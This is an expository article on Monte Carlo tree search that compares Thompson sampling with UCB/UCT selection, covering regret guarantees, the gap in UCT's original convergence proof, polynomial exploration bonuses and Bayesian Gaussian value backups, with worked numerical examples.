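# Thompson sampling in Monte Carlo tree search: regret guarantees and Bayesian value models

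## Tree search, bandits and Thompson sampling

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a family of planning algorithms, which choose what to do next by looking ahead. An MCTS program simulates many sequences of actions, stores the results in a tree that grows with each run, and then recommends one action. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) dates the name to 2006, when Coulom combined random simulation with a growing tree. Programs for the board game Go improved sharply soon afterwards.

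Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for clinical trials with two treatments, where doctors must assign each new patient a treatment while still learning which is better. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), the idea was then mostly unused until about 2010, when strong experimental results revived it.

At each node of the search tree, the program must decide which branch to follow, and the rule it uses determines where the computing effort goes. The usual rule scores each branch by its average result so far plus a bonus that is larger for branches tried less often. With Thompson sampling, the program instead keeps a probability distribution over each branch's value, draws one number from each distribution, and follows the branch with the highest draw.

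### Planning with a simulator

The standard model of the task is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. A policy assigns an action to every state. In the finite-horizon version, the agent takes a fixed number of actions, the horizon H, and tries to maximize the expected total reward. In the infinite-horizon version, a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The Q value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. A planner that had the exact Q values for the current state would only need to pick the action with the largest one.

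The planner can use a simulator instead of explicit transition probabilities. The simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state and a reward. In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), Kocsis and Szepesvári assumed only such a simulator, which they called a "generative model".

Exhaustive search is practical only in tiny problems. Even when each action has only one possible outcome, A actions over a horizon of H steps give A^H sequences, which is a trillion for ten actions and twelve steps. For this reason, Kocsis and Szepesvári argued for selective sampling. A search that considers only half the actions at every level reduces its work by a factor of 2 per level, or 4,096 over twelve levels. But to find out which half to drop, it must use some of the samples it is trying to save.

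### The four steps on a small tree

Each pass of MCTS has four steps. Selection starts at the root and follows branches down the existing tree until it reaches a node with an untried action. Expansion adds a child for that action. Simulation plays from the new child to the end of the task using a simple default policy, often uniformly random moves. Backpropagation, or backup, carries the result to every node on the path, raising each node's visit count by one and updating its average result. Many newer programs estimate the new node's value with a neural network instead of simulating play, so *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of neural MCTS, lists the third step as "evaluation".

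For example, a task might have two moves, each left or right, with a reward only at the end. The reward is 0 for left then left, 1 for left then right, and 0.6 for anything that begins with right. The best plan is left then right, but a player who moves at random after the first step averages only 0.5 after starting left and 0.6 after starting right.

On the first pass the tree holds only the root. The program adds the left child, plays a random second move, which is also left, and backs up 0. On the second pass it adds the right child and backs up 0.6. Both branches now have one visit, and from here on the program needs a selection rule.

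When the program runs out of time or passes, it recommends a root action, either the one with the highest average or the one with the most visits. These are usually the same action. Browne and colleagues report that the Go program Erica kept searching whenever they differed, which raised its win rate against GNU Go from 47% to 55%.

### The choice at a node as a bandit problem

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options, or arms, whose average rewards are unknown. Choosing an arm that has given high rewards uses a turn that could have gone to learning about the others. Kocsis and Szepesvári treated each node of the tree as a separate bandit. The arms are the actions available at that node, and an arm's reward is the total reward that the pass collects from the node onward.

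The bandit rule they used is UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". It picks the arm j with the highest score

x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

where x̄ⱼ is the average reward of arm j so far, nⱼ the number of times the program has tried it, and n the total number of tries over all arms. An untried arm counts as having an infinite score, so every arm gets one try before any gets two. The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average of independent rewards between 0 and 1 can stray from the true mean. With this bonus, the chance that an arm's true mean lies above its score is at most n⁻⁴.

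In the two-move task, UCB1 at the root produces these choices:

| Pass | Left: average + bonus | Right: average + bonus | Branch followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 + 1.18 | 0.60 + 1.18 | right | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 + 1.48 | 0.60 + 1.05 | right | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 + 1.67 | 0.60 + 0.96 | left | 1 |

The bonus of the left branch grows while the program is not visiting it, and on the fifth pass it outweighs the branch's lower average. The program then adds the child for left-right and finds the reward of 1. UCB1 measures uncertainty only by the visit count, so the score does not otherwise reflect how reliable the average of 0 was.

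### Thompson sampling

A Bayesian planner represents its uncertainty about each arm's mean reward as a probability distribution. It starts with a prior, the distribution before any data, and after each reward uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior, the distribution given the data so far.

Thompson sampling takes little computation when rewards are 0 or 1. The planner gives each arm a Beta(1,1) prior, which is uniform between 0 and 1. After S successes and F failures, the arm's posterior is Beta(S+1, F+1), which has mean (S+1)/(S+F+2) and narrows with more tries. At each step, Thompson sampling draws one number from every arm's posterior, plays the arm with the highest number, and updates that arm's counts.

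This procedure plays each arm with exactly the probability that the arm is best, given the data so far. Given those data, the planner's beliefs about the arms' true means, θ, follow the posterior, and its draws, θ′, come from that same posterior. The arm with the highest entry in θ′, which the planner plays, therefore has the same distribution as the arm with the highest entry in θ, which is the best arm. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) takes this equality as the definition of the method and gives its other name, probability matching. The planner never has to calculate the probabilities, because it needs only one draw per arm to choose which arm to play.

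Coulom's original tree search was already somewhat similar to Thompson sampling, because it selected moves by an estimate of the probability that they were better than the current best move.

Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms. The planner has tried arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 only five times, with 2 successes. Thompson sampling plays them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It almost never plays arm 2 because that arm's mean is almost certainly near 0.4, well below arm 1's 0.6. Arm 3 has the same average as arm 2, but its posterior, Beta(3,4), still puts 18% of its weight above 0.6. A greedy planner would play arm 1 forever, and one that occasionally picked an arm at random would needlessly try arm 2 as often as arm 3 when exploring. UCB1 favours arm 3 far more strongly than Thompson sampling does. It scores arm 3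 at 2.14 and arm 1 at 0.72, so it is certain to play arm 3 next, and would keep playing it for about 140 trials if its average stayed at 0.4.

### Estimates of 15 and 20

*A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (Greshler, Ben Eli and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to tree search. A search reaches a state with two actions, and a neural network estimates the value of action A at 15 ± 10 and of action B at 20 ± 2.

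We can treat these uncertainties as the standard deviations of two independent Gaussian posteriors. Thompson sampling follows A when the draw for A exceeds the draw for B. The draw for A minus the draw for B is Gaussian with mean 15 − 20 = −5 and variance 10² + 2² = 104, so its standard deviation is about 10.2. Thompson sampling therefore follows A with probability Φ(−5/10.2) ≈ 0.31, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If both uncertainties were ±2, this probability would be about 0.04.

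A count-based bonus does not depend on the figures ±10 and ±2, so it gives the same choices in both situations. Suppose each action has one visit and the estimates stay at 15 for A and 20 for B. The bonuses start equal, so the rule chooses B until B's bonus has fallen far enough below A's to offset the gap of 5. How long that takes depends on the constant that multiplies the bonus, which the programmer must choose because values like these lie far outside the range from 0 to 1. With a constant of 5, the rule chooses B four times before it tries A again, and with 2.5 it chooses B 23 times.

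Swapping the two uncertainties in the example, so that A is 15 ± 2 and B is 20 ± 10, leaves the probability that Thompson sampling follows A at 0.31, because this probability depends on the variances only through their sum. With two actions, the first draw therefore depends on how uncertain the ranking is, not on which action's value is more uncertain. That difference between the actions matters only once results start to arrive.

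### Doubt about a mean and noise in a reward

To update a Gaussian posterior the planner needs two separate quantities. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, write σ for the planner's uncertainty about an arm's mean and τ for the standard deviation of a single reward around that mean. After a reward R the posterior becomes

new mean = (μ/σ² + R/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

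new variance = 1 / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

Each new reward shrinks σ, the epistemic uncertainty, but not τ, the aleatoric uncertainty, which is a property of the task.

Action A starts at 15 ± 10, with noise τ = 5. A single result of 10 moves its mean to 11 and its uncertainty to about 4.5, which lowers the chance of following A from 31% to 3%. A single result of 25 instead moves the mean to 23 and raises the chance to 73%. For action B, at 20 ± 2, one result under the same noise only narrows the uncertainty from 2 to about 1.9. A trial of A is therefore far more useful to the planner than a trial of B, but the visit counts, one each, don't reflect this difference.

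Thompson sampling samples each arm's mean reward from the planner's posterior distribution over that mean, not from the predicted distribution of the next reward. Russo and colleagues warn that readers often confuse the two. Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and 0 otherwise, and the planner has already learned both probabilities exactly. Thompson sampling would draw 0.6 and 0.4 every time and always play the better arm. A planner that sampled each arm's next reward instead, and split ties evenly, would play the worse arm 40% of the time, however long it ran.

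### Three kinds of regret

Regret measures what a planner loses by not choosing the best arm. Let μᵢ be the mean reward of arm i, μ₁ the highest mean, and Δᵢ = μ₁ − μᵢ the gap of arm i. The expected cumulative regret after T steps is the sum over all arms of Δᵢ times the expected number of plays of arm i. With two arms whose means are 0.6 and 0.5, a planner that plays the worse arm in 30 of 100 steps has a cumulative regret of 30 × 0.1 = 3.

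Simple regret is the gap of the arm that the planner recommends at the end. If the planner in this example recommends the better arm, its simple regret is zero, whichever arms it tried earlier. Cumulative regret is the right measure for a clinical trial, because every step treats a patient. In planning, the steps are simulations that use computing time, but only the recommended action earns a reward in the world, so simple regret is the more natural measure. A bound on cumulative regret is still useful, because a planner that recommends the arm from a randomly chosen past step has an expected simple regret equal to its expected cumulative regret divided by T.

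Bayesian regret is cumulative regret averaged over both the randomness of the rewards and problems drawn from the prior. Unlike a guarantee for every fixed problem, a guarantee on Bayesian regret allows a planner to do badly on some problems, so long as the prior makes them rare.

### Finite-time bounds for the ordinary bandit

For almost eighty years Thompson sampling had little theory behind it. The first logarithmic bound came from Agrawal and Goyal, in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*: with two arms, expected cumulative regret is O(ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³). For more arms their bound depended rather badly on the gaps. They soon improved it. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved for N arms and any ε between 0 and 1 that

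E[R(T)] ≤ (1 + ε) · Σᵢ Δᵢ ln T / d(μᵢ, μ₁) + O(N/ε²)

where the sum runs over the arms that are not best, and d(μᵢ, μ₁) = μᵢ ln(μᵢ/μ₁) + (1 − μᵢ) ln((1 − μᵢ)/(1 − μ₁)) measures how hard it is to tell the two arms apart from their rewards. Apart from the factor 1 + ε, the leading term equals a lower bound of Lai and Robbins from 1985, which no reasonable bandit algorithm can beat in the long run. For means of 0.6 and 0.5 it comes to about 4.9 ln T, against 80 ln T in the standard guarantee for UCB1. Those are guarantees, not measured losses, and the O(N/ε²) term hides constants that depend on the means, so the comparison carries weight only for large T.

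That bound becomes useless as the gaps approach zero. The same paper therefore gives a second one that does not mention the gaps at all:

E[R(T)] ≤ O(√(N T ln T))

The gap-dependent regret bound implies one that doesn't depend on the gaps. Arms with gaps below √(N ln T / T) add at most √(N T ln T) regret in total, even if the planner plays nothing else. Each arm with a larger gap adds regret on the order of ln T/Δᵢ, so up to N such arms together also add at most on the order of √(N T ln T). No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(NT) on every problem, so this bound is within a factor of order √(ln T) of the best possible.

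The proof mainly compares a bad arm with the best arm. Let p be the probability that the next draw for the best arm exceeds a threshold slightly below the best mean. As long as neither the bad arm's average nor its draw is unusually high, the chance of playing the bad arm is at most (1 − p)/p times the chance of playing the best one. Each play of the best arm narrows its posterior, and 1/p approaches 1 exponentially fast, so plays of the bad arm become rare. The remaining regret comes from the early steps, when the bad arm's posterior is still wide.

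The theorems assume that each arm has a fixed reward distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, that successive rewards from an arm are independent draws unaffected by what the planner does with other arms, and that each reward arrives at once. Although the algorithm is Bayesian, the bounds hold for every fixed set of means, whether or not a uniform prior was a sensible belief about them. The proof covers rewards of 0 or 1. For a reward r in between, the planner tosses a coin that lands heads with probability r and records 1 for heads and 0 for tails, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out. This preserves the mean, so the guarantee still holds.

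Tree search often uses Gaussian priors, for which the regret bounds are slightly different. In the conference version of *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Agrawal and Goyal (2013) proved an upper bound of O(√(N T ln N)) for these priors and a matching lower bound, so regret grows faster than √(NT) on some problems. Bubeck and Liu (2013) showed in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* that Bayesian regret is at most 14√(NT) for any prior, provided the planner's prior is the one that generates the problems. The two results are compatible because Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, so a few problems with high regret can have little effect on it.

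The kind of guarantee also affects how much the choice of Gaussian prior matters. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* (2013) proves that a family of conservative priors attains the best possible long-run regret rate on fixed problems with Gaussian rewards. For Bayesian regret, *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) finds that a very wide prior adds a one-time amount of regret from initial exploration, after which regret grows as √T at a rate set mainly by the noise.

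Thompson sampling is not necessarily the best rule available, because it acts on one draw from the posterior without calculating what could be learned from a trial. Qu and colleagues computed a policy that accounts for this future information, and it had substantially lower cumulative regret than Thompson sampling in simulations of a simple Gaussian bandit.

### Why a tree node is a different bandit

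The assumption of a fixed reward distribution fails inside a search tree. The payoff of an action at the root depends on which actions the search takes further down, and those choices change as the search learns. Kocsis and Szepesvári therefore described the payoffs at a node as drifting. A bandit with changing reward distributions is non-stationary.

The two-move task shows the drift. Its rewards contain no randomness, yet the left branch returned 0 on the first pass and 1 on the fifth. On the sixth pass UCB1 goes left again, tries the one remaining child, and gets 0. The left branch now averages 1/3, although its true value is 1, since a player who goes left can then go right. The average will climb towards 1 only as the selection rule at the lower node chooses the good move more often. Until then, the right branch looks better at 0.6.

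The rewards are also not independent. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that every node above the lowest layer receives rewards generated by the bandit algorithms below it. Each payoff therefore depends on the history of the search and on everything that has happened in the subtree. A proof for trees has to handle both kinds of dependence. Even for UCB selection, which Kocsis and Szepesvári had adapted to the drift, Shah and colleagues found the original argument incomplete.

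The drift harms Thompson sampling because a Beta posterior treats the first result and the hundredth as equally good evidence about one unchanging mean. In a deeper tree, the good continuation on the left might take so long to find that the first 40 results there average 0.5. The posterior is then Beta(21,21), and a draw from it exceeds 0.6 just under 10% of the time. After 200 results with the same average, the probability falls to about 0.2%. The posterior is now concentrated around a value that was accurate only for the planner's earlier, weaker play, and the planner visits the left branch so rarely that the estimate may take very long to correct.

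A tree search with Thompson sampling therefore needs either a posterior that can follow the drift or a backup that does not average old results. In the two-move task, the program has reached both outcomes on the left, 0 and 1, after six passes. A backup that passes the larger value to the parent immediately gives the left branch its correct value.

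## UCT and the guarantees for UCB selection

The standard tree search, which Thompson sampling would replace, keeps the average of all past results at each branch and relies on the exploration bonus to allow for the drift. Kocsis and Szepesvári named it UCT, for "UCB applied to trees". UCT applies the UCB1 rule at every node, but with a more general bonus:

2Cₚ √(ln t / s)

Here t is the number of visits to the node, s is the number of visits to the branch, and Cₚ is a constant that must be large enough to cover the drift. Setting Cₚ = 1/√2 gives the UCB1 bonus.

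### The convergence claim of 2006

Kocsis and Szepesvári stated their main theorem for a horizon of H steps, rewards scaled between 0 and 1, and a bonus multiplied by H. After n passes, the expected average at the root differs from the optimal value by O(ln n / n). The probability of recommending a wrong action falls to zero as some negative power of n.

The proof works upwards from the bottom of the tree. At the lowest nodes the rewards form an ordinary bandit, so a bad action gets only O(ln n) of the n visits and lowers the node's average by O(ln n / n). Higher up, the payoff distributions change over time, so Kocsis and Szepesvári assumed two weaker properties instead of a fixed distribution. The expected average of each action's payoffs converges, and the probability that an average differs from its limit by more than the bonus is at most t⁻⁴. They argued that if the payoffs below a node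 have both properties, so do the payoffs that the node passes up.

They also tested UCT on 200 random game trees, with 200 runs on each. With B moves per position and depth D, UCT found the correct move after roughly B^(D/2) passes, about as many as alpha-beta, the classical method that skips branches that cannot affect the result. Plain Monte Carlo search with uniformly random moves levelled off at a substantial error rate. These experiments used a bonus that changed with depth, so they did not test the exact rule in the theorem.

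### Where the proof breaks down

By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of s independent results between 0 and 1 exceeds the mean by at least x with probability at most exp(−2sx²). This bound equals t⁻⁴ when x is the UCB1 bonus, √(2 ln t / s). A logarithmic bonus is therefore large enough only if the probability of an error of a given size falls exponentially with the number of results, a property called exponential concentration.

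The results that a bandit algorithm collects generally lack this property, even in an ordinary bandit. Suppose a node has one action that returns 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, and another that always returns 0.5. With probability 0.4^s, the first s tries of the better action all return 0. UCB1 then does not select that action again at least until its bonus √(2 ln t / s) reaches 0.5, at t = e^(s/8). Until then, the node passes results of about 0.5 to its parent instead of 0.6. The probability of such a run, in terms of t, is 0.4^s = t^(−7.3). If the results were independent, the probability that their average is 0.1 too low would be at most e^(−0.02t), which eventually becomes far smaller than any power of t.

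In the journal version of *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022), Shah and colleagues traced the error to a lemma in the longer technical report on UCT. The lemma requires a sequence of random variables to be conditionally independent, and in the tree they are not. The missing step may also be impossible to prove as stated, because the regret of UCB can concentrate only polynomially (Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári, 2009), and no strategy can do better in general without knowing the number of steps in advance (Salomon and Audibert, 2011).

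This gap in the proof does not show that UCT fails to converge. The logarithm grows without limit, so UCT keeps returning to every branch.

### A polynomial bonus, level by level

Shah and colleagues repaired the argument by assuming less about the payoffs and enlarging the bonus to match. In the case that gives the best rate, they require that the average of s payoffs from an action with limiting mean μ satisfies, in each direction,

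P(error of at least z/√s) ≤ β / z^ξ

for every z ≥ 1, with constants β > 1 and ξ > 0. This is polynomial concentration. To make the failure probability t^(−α), set β / z^ξ = t^(−α) and solve for z. The required bonus is z/√s, which equals β^(1/ξ) t^(α/ξ) / √s. They chose α = ξ/4, so the bonus is

β^(1/ξ) · t^(1/4) / s^(1/2)

An action with gap Δ now gets about √n of the n visits, because the bonus takes that many to fall below Δ/2. Under UCT it would get only about ln n. The extra visits lower the node's average by O(√n / n) = O(n^(−1/2)), a slower rate than the one claimed in 2006.

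Shah and colleagues then proved that the node's average also concentrates polynomially, with a new β and with exponent α − 1 in place of ξ. The parent can therefore use the same form of bonus with these new constants, and the argument repeats up to the root. The induction starts at the bottom of the tree, where independent bounded rewards satisfy the condition for any finite ξ.

The resulting theorem concerns a tree of fixed depth H whose leaves get their values from an existing estimate, such as a neural network, with error at most ε₀. If V̂ₙ is the average at the root after n passes and V* the optimal value, then

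|E[V̂ₙ] − V*| ≤ γ^H ε₀ + O(n^(−1/2))

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, search removes about 65% of the leaf error, and more passes at the same depth cannot remove the rest. The theorem assumes finitely many actions, bounded rewards, a single best action at every node, and deterministic transitions, meaning that each action leads to one known next state.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used a bonus proportional to t^(1/2)/s. Shah and colleagues noted that this bonus is also polynomial, but it falls outside the range of exponents their theorem covers.

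### The cost of depth

The rate n^(−1/2) is the same at every depth, but the constants change. The proof sums failure probabilities over all visit counts and all times, and this sum is finite only if α > 2 at the root. Each level down needs an α more than four times as large as the one above; α must exceed 9 at the second level, 37 at the third and about 610,000 at the tenth.

The multiplier β^(1/ξ) is a bigger problem because it grows so quickly from one level of the tree to the next. With K actions, rewards between −R and R and a smallest gap of Δ, each level's multiplier in the proof is at least 8RK/Δ² times the square of the one below. For two actions, R = 1 and gaps of 0.1, it exceeds 1,600 one level above the lowest choice and 4 billion two levels above. With a bonus that large, the search would try all actions almost equally often for longer than any computer could run. A program that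 uses a smaller multiplier because it works well in experiments is not covered by the guarantee.

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a problem on which UCT takes an enormous time to find the best path. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the 2007 proof and extended the result to AlphaZero's selection rule.

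In this problem, the player chooses between stopping and continuing at each of D steps. Stopping at the first step pays 1 − 1/D, stopping at the second pays 1 − 2/D, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing all the way pays 1. The rewards get worse the deeper the search goes, until the very end, so the averages keep drawing it back to the earliest exit. Orseau and Munos derived lower bounds on the number of passes before the search first reaches the reward of 1:

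| Selection rule | Bonus | Lower bound on passes | For D = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | √(2 ln t / s) | about D − 3 log₂D − 3 nested exponentials | 14 nested exponentials |
| Polynomial UCT | t^(1/4) / s^(1/2) | 2^(2^(D − 2 − 4 log₂D)) | 2^1,024 |
| AlphaZero | c√t / (s + 1) | 2^(2^(D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD))) | 2^524,288 for c = 2 |

An exhaustive search of a full binary tree of depth 32 would visit only 2³² leaves, or about 4 billion. The AlphaZero bound assumes that the neural network gives both actions equal probability, so it might not apply to a network that favours continuing. A search that never visits the same final state twice also avoids the problem. But the bounds rule out any general guarantee that UCB selection finds a good plan in reasonable time, whether the bonus is logarithmic or polynomial.

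### Random transitions and other extensions

In *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025) extended the result to planning problems with random transitions, where an action leads to one of several states with fixed probabilities. Because the draws of the next state are independent, they could use Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far each state's observed frequency is from its probability. From this they derived polynomial concentration for each action's payoffs, then applied the argument of Shah and colleagues to the choice among actions. In a test on FrozenLake, a small grid world with random movement, the error at one state and its spread over ten random seeds both shrank as the number of simulations grew. The user still has to estimate the gap between the best and second-best actions to calculate suitable exploration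 constants.

Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, had already obtained the n^(−1/2) rate for random transitions, using a backup that can weight high values more heavily than an ordinary average. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) extends the approach to continuous problems, with a polynomial rate, and *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) extends it to planners that penalize risk. The corrected method is thus well established, but it relies on polynomial bonuses, and none of these extensions proves the original claim for the logarithmic bonus.

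### The objection from simple regret

All these theorems bound the error of the estimated value at the root, but a planner needs to choose a good action. Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, objected that UCB is designed to limit cumulative regret, although only the final action counts. Once the search is confident which action is best, visiting that action again is of little use.

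Keeping cumulative regret low conflicts with recommending the best action reliably. An algorithm with low cumulative regret rarely tries bad actions, so it has little evidence that they are bad. After about c ln n tries, the chance that an action's average is still misleading is roughly e^(−c′ ln n) = n^(−c′), where the constant c′ depends on the gap, so it falls only polynomially in n. If the planner instead divides its n passes equally among K actions, each gets n/K tries and the chance of a wrong recommendation falls exponentially in n.

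The argument applies equally to Thompson sampling. With means of 0.6 and 0.5, the leading term of the Agrawal and Goyal bound allows about 450 tries of the worse arm in 10,000 steps. If we ignore the influence of earlier results on the sampling, the gap of 0.1 is about 4 standard errors, compared with about 10 if each arm were tried 5,000 times. Thompson sampling's near-optimal cumulative regret is therefore a handicap when the planner has many passes and only the final recommendation counts.

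With fewer passes, dividing them equally can still be worse than using UCB. Tolpin and Shimony noted that UCB usually has lower simple regret than uniform sampling in experiments, despite its weaker bound. They proposed two rules that explore more than UCB without dividing the passes equally. One gives half the passes to the action with the best average so far and spreads the other half over the rest. The other replaces the logarithm in the UCB bonus with a square root, making the bonus proportional to n^(1/4)/s^(1/2), the form Shah and colleagues later needed for their proof. On random bandits with 32 arms, averaged over 10,000 runs, both rules had lower simple regret than UCB at every number of samples tested.

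In a tree, Tolpin and Shimony used these rules only at the root and kept UCB below it. The value passed from a lower node to its parent must be accurate, and if that value is an average of results, every visit to a bad action lowers it. In an ordinary bandit, the expected average falls short of the best mean by exactly the cumulative regret divided by the number of visits. Low cumulative regret is therefore a sensible goal at lower nodes when the backup is an average, whether the search uses UCB or Thompson sampling. The combined search outperformed UCT in most of their tests, which included random two-level trees and a sailing problem with changing wind.

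Domshlak and Feldman's *To UCT, or not to UCT?* likewise argued that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for planning one decision at a time. Some current programs have adopted the distinction. GumbelMCTS, a 2022 successor to AlphaZero's search, uses Sequential Halving at the root. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes this method as dividing the passes equally among rounds and dropping half the actions after each round. With 16 actions and 64 passes, there are four rounds of 16 passes, in which each surviving action gets 1, 2, 4 and then 8 passes.

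In *Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search*, Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) built a parallel search around Sequential Halving, and the search outperformed GumbelMCTS on discrete and continuous tasks. However, the experiments in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* showed no benefit from adding Sequential Halving to a different parallel search. The guarantee for Sequential Halving also assumes fixed reward distributions, but those at the root change as the tree grows.

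*Beyond Expected Values* (2026) proves an n^(−1/2) bound on "simple regret", but defines the term as the expected difference between the true and estimated values of the root. If a search overestimates the root's value, this difference can be negative even when the search recommends a bad action.

### Best-arm identification in trees

Best-arm identification is the bandit problem of finding the best arm reliably with as few samples as possible. Kaufmann and Koolen (2017), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Best Arm Identification*, applied it to a tree that the planner knows in advance, where each leaf gives independent random results with a fixed mean. They required that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the search stops and recommends an action whose value is within ε of the best, whereas UCT has no such stopping rule.

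One alternative to UCT keeps a confidence interval for every leaf. At a node where the planner moves, the lower limit is the highest of the children's lower limits, and the upper limit is the highest of their upper limits. At an opponent's node, the search takes the lowest of each. If every leaf interval contains the leaf's true mean, then every interval in the tree contains the node's true value. UCT's bonus does not guarantee this, because UCT averages all results from below a node, including those from bad moves.

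At the root, the search compares the action that currently looks best (the leader) with a challenger, the other action with the highest upper limit. It picks whichever of the two has the wider interval and descends to a leaf, choosing the child with the highest upper limit at the planner's nodes and the child with the lowest lower limit at the opponent's. It stops when the challenger's upper limit exceeds the leader's lower limit by less than ε.

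For one version, Kaufmann and Koolen proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the recommendation is correct and the number of leaf samples is at most

20C · [ln(20CL/δ) + ln ln(20CL/δ) + 1], with C = Σ 1 / max(Δ_ℓ², Δ*², ε²)

where L is the number of leaves and the sum runs over all of them. Δ* is the gap between the two best root actions, and Δ_ℓ is the largest difference in value between a node and its parent on the path from the root to leaf ℓ. A leaf therefore needs few samples if some move on the way to it is clearly bad.

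For the stop-or-continue problem, this bound is much smaller than those for UCB selection. With D = 32, the tree has 33 leaves and the gap at the root is 1/32, so C is at most 33 × 32² = 33,792. For δ = 0.1 and ε = 0, the search needs at most about 16 million samples, while polynomial UCT needs at least 2^1,024 passes. The comparison favours identification, because that search receives the whole tree at the start, but it shows that the nested exponentials come from the selection rule and the averaging, not from the problem's inherent difficulty.

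The sample bound can be improved. Nameki, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found an algorithm that decides whether the root's value reaches a given threshold using the optimal number of samples in the limit of small δ. This number follows a simple recursion. Suppose confirming that one child reaches the threshold takes about 10 ln(1/δ) samples, and confirming the other takes 20 ln(1/δ). At the planner's node, one good child is enough, so 10 ln(1/δ) samples suffice. At an opponent's node, both children must reach the threshold, which takes 30 ln(1/δ) samples to confirm. A modified version of the algorithm identifies a good next action. *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) addresses the related problem in which the number of samples is fixed beforehand.

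Nameki and colleagues point out that most recent theory of this kind assumes a fixed tree, because sampling and tree growth are hard to analyse together. The full tree for Go has around 10^172 nodes, so a program has to cut it off and estimate the values of the leaves by random play. The guarantee then applies to the best action according to those estimates, which may not be the best move in the game.

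## Gaussian node values in Bayesian tree search, 2010

A backup can take the maximum of the children's values instead of averaging past results, but the maximum of uncertain estimates is also uncertain. Tesauro, Rajan and Segal (2010), in *Bayesian Inference in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, therefore gave every node a probability distribution over its value and passed these distributions up the tree. Their method, Bayes-UCT, computes the posteriors that Thompson sampling needs, but it selects branches by adding an exploration bonus to each branch's estimated value.

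### From leaf results to interior nodes

Only the leaves receive data. In the experiments, each leaf returned a reward of 1 with a fixed, unknown probability and 0 otherwise, so the planner could place a Beta prior on that probability and update it by counting wins and losses, as in an ordinary bandit.

The planner calculates the distribution of every other node from those of its children. Where the planner moves, the node is worth the maximum of its children's values, and where an opponent moves, the minimum. If the children's values are independent, the largest lies below x only when each of them does, so the cumulative distribution functions multiply:

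F_max(x) = F₁(x) · F₂(x) · … · F_K(x)

At an opponent's node, replacing F with 1 − F in the same product gives the probability that the smallest value exceeds x. For five untried leaves with uniform priors, F_max(x) = x⁵, so the node's mean value is 5/6, or 1/6 if the opponent chooses. The number of options therefore affects a node's estimated value before the first trial, whereas an average of random results would be near 1/2 whichever player chooses.

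This backup also avoids the drift that makes averages unreliable. A leaf's payoff distribution never changes, so its old results stay valid. The planner recalculates the interior distributions from the current leaf posteriors, so the search's earlier, weaker choices are not averaged into them.

The argument requires a fixed set of leaves, which Tesauro and colleagues assumed. When a program grows its tree, the results at a new leaf come from playouts, which are games simulated under the default policy. These results therefore measure the value of play under that policy rather than the value of the best play.

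### The maximum of two Gaussians

Multiplying the distribution functions on a grid of 1,000 points gives nearly exact answers, but it is too slow for practical use. Tesauro and colleagues instead replaced each node's distribution with a Gaussian. They used formulas that Clark (1961) had published in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*. For two Gaussian values with means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation ρ, let

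s = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) and α = (μ₁ − μ₂) / s

Their maximum then has

mean m = μ₁Φ(α) + μ₂Φ(−α) + sφ(α)

variance = (μ₁² + σ₁²)Φ(α) + (μ₂² + σ₂²)Φ(−α) + (μ₁ + μ₂)sφ(α) − m²

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The paper by Tesauro and colleagues leaves out the square root in s, a misprint. Hennig (2009), in *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables*, gives the correct form.

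For the earlier example of action A at 15 ± 10 and action B at 20 ± 2, with independent values, s = √104 ≈ 10.2 and α ≈ −0.49. This gives Φ(α) ≈ 0.31 and φ(α) ≈ 0.354. The mean is

15 × 0.31 + 20 × 0.69 + 10.2 × 0.354 ≈ 18.4 + 3.6 = 22.0

The variance is about 505.6 − 486.1 = 19.5, so the standard deviation is about 4.4.

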